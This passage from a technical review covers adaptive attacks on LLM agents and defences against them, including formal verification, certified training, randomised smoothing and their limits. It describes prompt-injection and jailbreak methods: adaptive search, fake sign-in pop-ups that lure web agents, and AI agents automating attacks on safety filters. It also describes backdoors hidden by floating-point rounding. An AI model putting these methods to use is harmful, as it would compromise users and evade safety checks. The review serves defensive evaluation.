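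An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, in which three models attacked one another in 21 simulated office and security tasks. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, the rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Across all the contests, about 0.3% of first attempts worked. At that rate, 15 independent tries would produce a success in roughly 5% of contests, but the attackers succeeded in 11.4%.

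On three of the tasks, the team directly tested the effect of learning. With the same number of tries, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one without that memory won none. Memory also helped defenders. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and 31.5% when it could see the earlier rounds. A provider that links a user's attempts may therefore stop more attacks than one that judges each attempt alone.

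Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks word for word. The replayed attacks worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they were developed against and 11.8% against the other two, which helps explain why testing against a fixed set of attacks gives false confidence. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI's contest showed the same one-way pattern.

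### How realistic these attackers are

Few criminals have the parameters of their target, a copy of the defence and a budget for thousands of attempts. Schwinn and colleagues consider attackers without limits more useful for checking an evaluation than for representing a realistic threat, and want the threat model to include the cost of an attack. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break, and that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on rented processors is not secure in the way encryption is. Such a break is a good reason to reject a developer's claim of robustness, but a company can't use it to estimate how many attacks to expect.

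When the evolutionary search succeeded, it needed a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, which is few enough for many real attackers to make. Even without information about how MELON worked, the search beat it 76% of the time.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with even less to work with. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to any parameters, and could test at most ten versions of each page. The pages showed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, with a button that led to the attacker's site or started a download. An attack counted as successful if the agent typed into the attacker's sign-in form, granted a permission or requested the file. The average success rate was about 92%, both for agents that see only screenshots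 and for those that also read the page's code.

Adaptation explains only part of that figure, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups. Its effect is clearest for SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an attack. When SnapGuard protected agents that read the page's code, the attack's success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% once the attacker adapted. The finished pages also worked on two other models that the attacker had never queried, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. An attacker could therefore practise on a freely available model and then attack a different one without testing on it first.

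However, Zhang and colleagues' main agent was a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and most of Nasr and colleagues' targets were research systems. Stronger models are more resistant. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive jailbreak attack with a fixed number of queries against three open models. It succeeded 98% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash, and adding Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, reduced this only to 97.9%. The choice of model made a far larger difference than the filter, as the attack succeeded 19.4% of the time against Kimi K3 with no added defence.

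Results on research systems can't predict the failure rate of a leading commercial product. They better indicate how misleading a static test can be, and commercial systems look similar in that respect. The attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini was 0% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 75% with Nasr and colleagues' search. The filters they broke include a Google product, Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that restrict an agent's actions in advance, and most of their attacks could not have worked against those.

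### Defences that raise the attacker's cost

An imperfect defence can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard, the most resistant filter in their tests, cut the search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71% and raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46. The extra queries would make little difference to an attacker who can test in private, but they could stop one whose account the provider closes after a few suspicious messages. However, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which is too large a drop for most products.

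Zhang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they retrained a detector on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attack fell from about 90% to 0%, but the detector then raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups. The 0% figure is for the fixed attack and does not measure how well the retrained detector would do against an attacker who adapted to it.

Le and colleagues' own defence adapts without retraining. After each attack that an AI judge marks as successful, it writes a general rule about what went wrong and adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions in later tasks. Two adaptive attacks succeeded between 7% and 18% of the time across the three models. The improvement over the best rival defence was large for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where the rival let through 35% or more of attacks, but only two to three percentage points for Kimi K3. The attackers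 revised their prompts according to the agent's replies, which is a weaker test than attacking the defence itself. An attacker might mislead the judge or get harmful rules into the memory, and Le and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned memories compromised learning agents.

### AI systems that search for attacks

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own analysis. AI agents now do some of this work. According to *Claudini* (2026), a paper on automated attack research, the best agents in an earlier benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, broke 21% of real defences for image classifiers and 75% of simpler ones written as exercises.

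The *Claudini* experiments gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones under a fixed limit on computation. The agent wrote an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, typically for 100 rounds. Its best algorithm, developed on three smaller, unrelated models, made Meta SecAlign output a word of the attacker's choice in all 50 test cases. The best existing algorithm succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning. Another of the agent's algorithms got up to 80% of 40 harmful requests past an open safety filter from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

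Both attacks needed the target's parameters. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agent did much worse when it started with only one method. Even so, *Claudini* makes a reasonable case that developers should run this kind of search as a minimum test. The search takes little expert time, and a defence that fails it would also fail against a skilled person with the same access.

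In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) automated more of the reasoning and did so without access to the target's parameters. Before their system writes an attack, it must state why the attack should work and what would disprove that explanation. It keeps explanations that at least three experiments confirm. The team tested it on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with three Chinese models in place of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own. With one attempt at each new task, its attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method. The advantage was uneven, and on one of the three benchmarks the attacks published with that benchmark worked about as well.

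Such explanations also help defenders, because they identify the condition that makes an attack possible. When Mao and colleagues patched those conditions, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points. The natural next test would be to repeat the search on the patched agents, since the retrained Go programs also looked secure until researchers trained new attackers against them.

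## Proving that no small change alters the output

A model that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Formal verification removes that doubt for one stated property of one model, because a proof covers every input in the stated set, including those no attacker has tried. If the verifier is correct and the attacker stays within that set, knowing how the defence works does not help. But proofs take a lot of computation, and the networks that are easiest to verify do worse on ordinary inputs.

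### The property

For an image classifier, the usual property is that the correct class keeps the highest score whatever an attacker does within the budget. If F(x)_j is the score for class j and z is the correct class, the margin at an input x is

m(x) = F(x)_z − max_{j≠z} F(x)_j

and the property is

min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} m(x + δ) > 0

An attack such as PGD gives an upper bound on this minimum, since the minimum can be no higher than the margin reached by any change the attack tries. A verifier computes a lower bound. If that bound is positive, no change within the budget can fool the classifier on that image. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

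Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change alters the output. The model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest known attack.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how verifiers work:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
margin = h2 − h1

At the input (0.5, 0.3), h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.8, so the margin is 0.6. The function max(0, s) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of neural networks. The unit is on and outputs s when s is positive, and is off and outputs zero when s is negative.

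### Exact solving

If no unit could switch on or off within the budget, the network would be a linear function there, and a computer could quickly find its smallest margin. Units that can switch make the problem hard, because an exact method may have to consider both states of each one. With n such units there are 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

Mixed-integer programming writes each choice as a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h satisfies

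h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = s, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A general-purpose optimiser then searches all the inputs and all the values of a for the smallest margin.

Constraint solvers check whether any input violates the property being verified. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to handle ReLU units. The solver temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible range of other units, and splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

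Reluplex took at most 93 seconds to check each of eight simple test properties of 300-unit networks. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three of them in about a second each but reached its four-hour limit on the other five, because those required splitting the problem into cases.

No exact method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete by showing how to build one that evaluates any given logical formula of a standard type. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, which no known method can always do. This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

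### Interval bounds

The way to get a lower limit on the margin with the least computation is to carry a range of possible values through the network. Each input starts as the range from x − ε to x + ε, and the verifier works out the smallest and largest value each unit could take, one layer at a time. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network normally.

With ε = 0.1 in the example, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. Then x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, and x1 + x2 between 0.6 and 1.0. The margin is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which proves the property.

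With ε = 0.2, h1 can be as large as 0.6 and h2 as small as 0.4, so the method gives a lower limit of −0.2 and proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is loose because h1 reaches 0.6 only when x1 = 0.7, while h2 falls to 0.4 only when x1 = 0.3, and x1 cannot be both at once. Interval bounds treat each unit separately, even when two units share an input. In a deep network the error grows from layer to layer, until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

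### Linear bounds

Verifiers of the CROWN family keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. A unit that cannot switch within the budget is already linear. For one that can, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of its graph:

h ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is h ≥ a·s, where a can be any slope from 0 to 1.

With ε = 0.2, x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so h1 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.15. The sum x1 + x2 never falls below 0.4, so h2 equals x1 + x2 exactly. Substituting both into the margin gives

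margin ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.15

This has a minimum of 0.1, at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.1. Linear bounds therefore prove the property that interval bounds failed to prove.

In a larger network, the verifier starts from the margin and makes these substitutions backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Every allowed slope for the lower lines gives a valid bound, so a refinement called α-CROWN uses gradients to search for the slopes that give the tightest bound. The calculation runs well on GPUs.

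### Branch and bound

With ε = 0.25, linear bounds fail too. They give −0.05, although the true minimum is 0.1. The verifier can then pick a unit that may switch and treat its two states as separate cases. In the example, it splits on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2, and the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. This is at least 0.2 for ε = 0.2 and at least 0.1 for ε = 0.25.
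- If x1 < x2, then h1 = 0, and the margin is x1 + x2. This is at least 0.4 for ε = 0.2 and at least 0.3 for ε = 0.25.

Both cases are positive, so the property holds. The split works because the verifier keeps the formulas, so x1 cancels. With interval bounds alone, the case x1 ≥ x2 would still give −0.2 for ε = 0.2.

| ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | True minimum, found by splitting if needed |
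|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.05 | 0.1 |

The property is false above ε = 0.3. For example, the margin at (0.5, −0.01) is −0.02, so a verifier can return that point as a counterexample.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure, discarding every case with a positive bound and splitting the others again. Like exact solvers, it always reaches the right answer given enough time, but in the worst case it has to work through every combination. Better bounds let it discard cases sooner. The β-CROWN refinement builds the on and off decisions into the linear bounds, which keeps each case quick to calculate. Many verifiers also run an attack first, because a single counterexample proves that a small change can alter the output.

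### Training a network that is easy to verify

Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 that had 73.26% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The network may well be safe on many of the others, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

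Certified training makes verification easier by using a verifier's bounds in the training loss. The simplest version computes the lowest margins that interval bounds allow and trains the network as if those were its real outputs. If x_adv is the image that an attack finds, then

L(F(x_adv), z) ≤ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(F(x + δ), z) ≤ L_interval(x, z)

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the attacks it finds, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training instead reduces a provable upper bound, which the true worst case cannot exceed. It also moves the network towards parameters that keep the ranges used to compute that bound narrow.

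Surprisingly, the loosest bounds work best in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) relays one explanation, that tighter bounds make the loss jump abruptly as the parameters change, which makes it hard to reduce. The looser interval bounds give a smoother loss but constrain the network heavily, which greatly lowers clean accuracy.

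Newer methods therefore mix the two sides. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses the loss

(1 − α)·L(F(x_adv), z) + α·L_interval(x, z)

The mixture is no longer a strict upper limit on the worst case, but this doesn't weaken the proof, which comes from a verifier that runs after training. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar loss of their own. As they lowered α, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

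Both 2026 papers add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design that does not need to be certified. De Palma trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, and Melis and colleagues train it to give the teacher's class probabilities even when its own input is under attack.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares these methods, mostly using figures that Melis and colleagues collected. The row for retuned MTL-IBP comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which lists networks made for one of the contest's benchmarks.

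| Method | ε = 2/255: clean / certified accuracy | ε = 8/255: clean / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Retuned MTL-IBP | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |
| Teacher's features (De Palma) | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| Teacher's probabilities (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
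| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

At a perturbation budget of ε = 2/255, the best certified accuracy is 66.04%, with 83.54% clean accuracy. At the standard budget of 8/255, certified accuracy falls to 40.39% and clean accuracy to 54.84%. The leading adversarially trained network has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at the standard budget, but it is also much larger and was trained on far more images, so the need for a proof does not explain the whole gap. Few products could use a classifier that gets 45% of ordinary images wrong, even with a guarantee on 40% of them.

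SortNet is instead designed so that if no input value moves by more than ε, no score does either. If the top score leads every other score by more than 2ε on the original image, no such change can alter the predicted class. De Palma notes that networks of this type improve further with generated training images. For ReLU networks, all the newer methods together have raised certified accuracy at 8/255 by only about half a percentage point over interval bounds alone, and De Palma suspects that such networks have a fundamental limit there.

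Certified accuracy may understate how robust a network is, because a verifier can run out of time. For the retuned network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 6.58% of the test images, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the same network had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% and it could be the more robust of the two. Across the six networks that Ladner and colleagues list, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of running time without giving an answer. The hardware for such checks is also expensive. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used a cluster with four H100 GPUs in each machine.

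### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The contest is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

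α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that ran PGD and then linear bounds, with no splitting, settled 1,551.

Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. It made no errors, while α,β-CROWN made one. Vibecheck's makers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, which ran mostly on Opus 4.8, so writing a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist programming.

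The winner's results vary a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
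| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the contest, but some of its 18 properties let the attacker change only one pixel, so few units can switch. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, even with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, because they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks and left out the problems that basic CROWN-style bounds can solve, so the unsettled share would be lower on randomly chosen images.

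Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result is doubtful because the benchmark has hardly any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them. The networks tested round their parameters to +1 or −1 to save energy. Nobody had trained them to be easy to verify, as far as their description shows, and some properties allowed large changes to the input, up to 15 steps out of 255.

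The benchmark's sentence classifier shows how verification can apply to text. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each test takes generated rewordings of one sentence, draws the smallest box that contains all their lists, and checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The classifier had been trained adversarially on such boxes, but this property held for only 418 of the 1,080 tested. A proof for one box would not cover a new rewording that falls outside it.

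VGG-16 is also small compared with a modern language model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned has 13 billion parameters, 94 times as many as VGG-16. It consists of transformer layers, which are hard to verify even in small models. For large models, developers have to rely on weaker guarantees, such as those from randomised smoothing, which hold only with a stated probability.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

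The best-known practical case is ACAS Xu, a system that provides turning advice for an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they made 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. The possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

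Earlier versions of the system were tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore used Reluplex to check ten properties of a prototype. Some cover wide ranges of situations, which makes them more demanding than robustness around a single input.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
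| Never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| A good score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks; 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left" | Counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |
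| Never a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | Timed out on the one network tested | No result |

The checks that finished took a total of about ten days of computing. The counterexample in the table confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed in 35 networks. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the property.

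Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to five inputs altered one network's output. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the output, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. For another, it proved that changes of up to 0.025 were safe but found a change within 0.05 that altered the output.

Verifiers have since become much faster. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each. The tools ran on modern GPUs, but most of the gain probably comes from better bounds. The ACAS Xu networks are also unusually well suited to verification. Because they have only five inputs, a verifier can divide the range of situations into small boxes and prove the property in each one, which is not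 practical for an image with thousands of colour values.

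## Statistical guarantees and what a proof leaves out

The verifiers in the last section follow a range of inputs through every unit of a network, so they struggle with large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, has the network classify each one, and takes a vote. The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, so it works for a network of any size or design, but it is statistical, holding with a stated probability that is usually 99.9%. Most researchers use the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

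### Certifying an image by vote

To certify one image, the developer does the following:

1. Make 100 noisy copies by adding to every colour value a random number from a bell curve (a Gaussian) with standard deviation σ. Classify them all and note the most common class.
2. Make many more copies, typically 100,000, and count how many get that class.
3. Turn the count into p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the class.
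4. If p is above one half, certify that no change with an ℓ2 length below R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner of the vote. Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16. A lower bound of 0.99 requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to agree.

The formula works because a small change to the image hardly moves such a wide cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that gives the winning class to a share p of the original cloud, and asked which of them would lose the most votes when an attacker shifts the cloud by δ. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and after the shift the class still gets a share of

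Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The class's guaranteed share of the vote stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the class with at least 91% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the votes alone.

The number of samples caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is only p = α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the caps are:

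| Noisy copies | Highest possible p | Largest possible R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times the computation and adds 0.26 to the radius. More noise raises the cap on the radius faster but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

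### Denoisers and certified accuracy on ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise added. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing models without retraining them. They first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which has learned to remove this kind of noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. They run the denoiser for one step instead of the usual hundreds, which saves computation and improves accuracy, probably because each further step adds new noise and invents detail to replace what that noise destroys. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, so together they are about six times the size of VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 verification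 contest.

Denoisers make mistakes, and *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) points out that a cleaned image may no longer show the original object. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this with a kind of adversarial training, in which they search for the noise that the denoiser handles worst and train the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead train one network to denoise and classify in a single pass.

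The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Images tested | Time to certify one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 | 1 min 50 s |
| Denoiser and ordinary classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 1,000 | 3 min 52 s |
| Single network (Lei and colleagues) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | Not given | 500 | 1 min 41 s |
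| Denoiser and specially trained classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 | Not given |

The times are only a rough guide, because the processors differ and the 3 min 52 s comes from Lei and colleagues' re-run with a smaller classifier and only 10,000 copies. The figures in the last row are the highest, but they are based on 100 images, so each could be off by about 9 points and 74% may be no better than 71.1%. Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison within their own setup is better evidence. At a radius of 0.5, an untouched classifier reached 62%, one trained on randomly noised and cleaned images reached 68%, and theirs reached 74%.

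These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could move one pixel across its whole range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a standard ImageNet image moves each one by less than one step. The max-norm budget of 4/255 on the ImageNet leaderboard allows changes of length up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table. The 74% here therefore can't be compared with the 59.7% robust accuracy of the leading adversarially trained model.

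### Paying for the guarantee

*RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images at Cohen and colleagues' speed would take over 1,500 hours on one processor. A service that needs only the answer, without a certificate, can use far fewer noisy copies of each image. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right on 65% of images, but it abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker may only want to stop the service from answering, and a change slightly smaller than R can do this by bringing the vote close to a tie.

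Several groups have tried to reduce the number of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified model and reports a speed-up of nearly ten times. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce computation further by weakening the guarantee. They run the full certificate on a few hundred sample images and use the results to set a threshold for a faster test that uses only one noisy copy. At a radius of 0.14, this cut the number of passes through the network from 2,000 to 51, but certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy fell from 47.6% to 28.0%.

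Averaged over many inputs, the low-compute test wrongly approves at most 5%, whatever small changes an attacker makes to them. But this guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the original images. An attacker who can submit any image could look for the kinds on which the test does worst, so the method suits monitoring and auditing better than defending a system under deliberate attack.

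Zargarbashi and colleagues also compare smoothing with networks that, like SortNet, limit by design how fast the scores can change. These networks give an exact certificate in a single pass. The largest, LipNeXt-2B, has about two billion parameters and a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Developers can therefore get exact guarantees for large networks if they design for them from the start, though at that radius smoothing certifies more images with a much smaller network.

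Cost has kept proofs of either kind out of most products. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported no known certified system in use at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports NIST's view that the very high cost of formal verification has prevented its wide adoption.

### A stable answer may still be wrong

A certificate shows that a classifier's answer stays the same within the radius, even if that answer is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a clean photograph of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate for that photograph shows that the classifier will make the same mistake on every altered version within the radius.

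A certificate also doesn't show whether an attacker has already altered the image. If an attacker adds a sticker that changes the image by far more than the budget, the classifier may give it the wrong label. Most noisy copies of the altered image may get that label too, so the wrong answer can earn a certificate with a large radius R. A service that displayed certificates as a sign of trustworthiness would mislead its users in such cases. The certificate supports only the claim that if the attacker changed the image by less than R, the original would have received the same label.

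Backdoors can survive certification for the same reason. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range has a length of about 17, far outside any radius in the table, so a backdoored network could pass certification on every clean test image. Whether a certificate covers a trigger depends on the trigger's size and the norm used. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits has a length of at most 1.0, so an ℓ2 certificate of 1.16 would cover it, but a max-norm certificate of 8/255 would not. Certificates against the poisoned data itself require a method that works on the training set.

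A verifier can also check the wrong property, as Katz and colleagues found with the collision-avoidance networks. Those networks had five well-defined inputs, and the researchers could check the properties against expert knowledge, but no comparable list of properties captures what people mean by a safe chatbot.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Proofs usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. In exact arithmetic, or in double precision, the answer is 1. The order of the additions can also change the result, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

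*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that attackers can use floating-point errors to make a verifier accept wrong results. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) shows that smoothing has the same weakness by constructing a simple classifier that receives false certificates, and it gives a corrected procedure.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that rounding can trigger a backdoor. A malicious supplier can put a sum like the one above inside a network and make harmful behaviour depend on its result. The sum never triggers that behaviour in exact arithmetic, so a proof of safety that assumes exact arithmetic is correct. On a machine with a certain precision or order of operations, the behaviour appears for ordinary inputs. All the verifiers they tested missed the backdoor,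 including ones that allow for their own rounding errors, because these verifiers bound the exact result and not the result that the deployed machine will compute.

The danger from rounding depends on who made the network. Rounding could change the answer of an honest developer's network only where the margin is almost zero, and requiring a slightly larger margin should deal with most such cases. But if a buyer uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, the stranger can design the network around the verifier's assumptions. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have known limits, as a possible solution. Otherwise, the proof has to cover the hardware and software that will run the network, and the operator has to keep using both.

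### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers are large programs, and their mistakes are hard to notice. When a verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a counterexample, either the property holds or both tools have missed something. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks whose right answers are known. Its developers trained 26 networks to make errors at chosen points but almost nowhere else, so that ordinary attacks would miss the errors. The networks contain 206 of these hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest.

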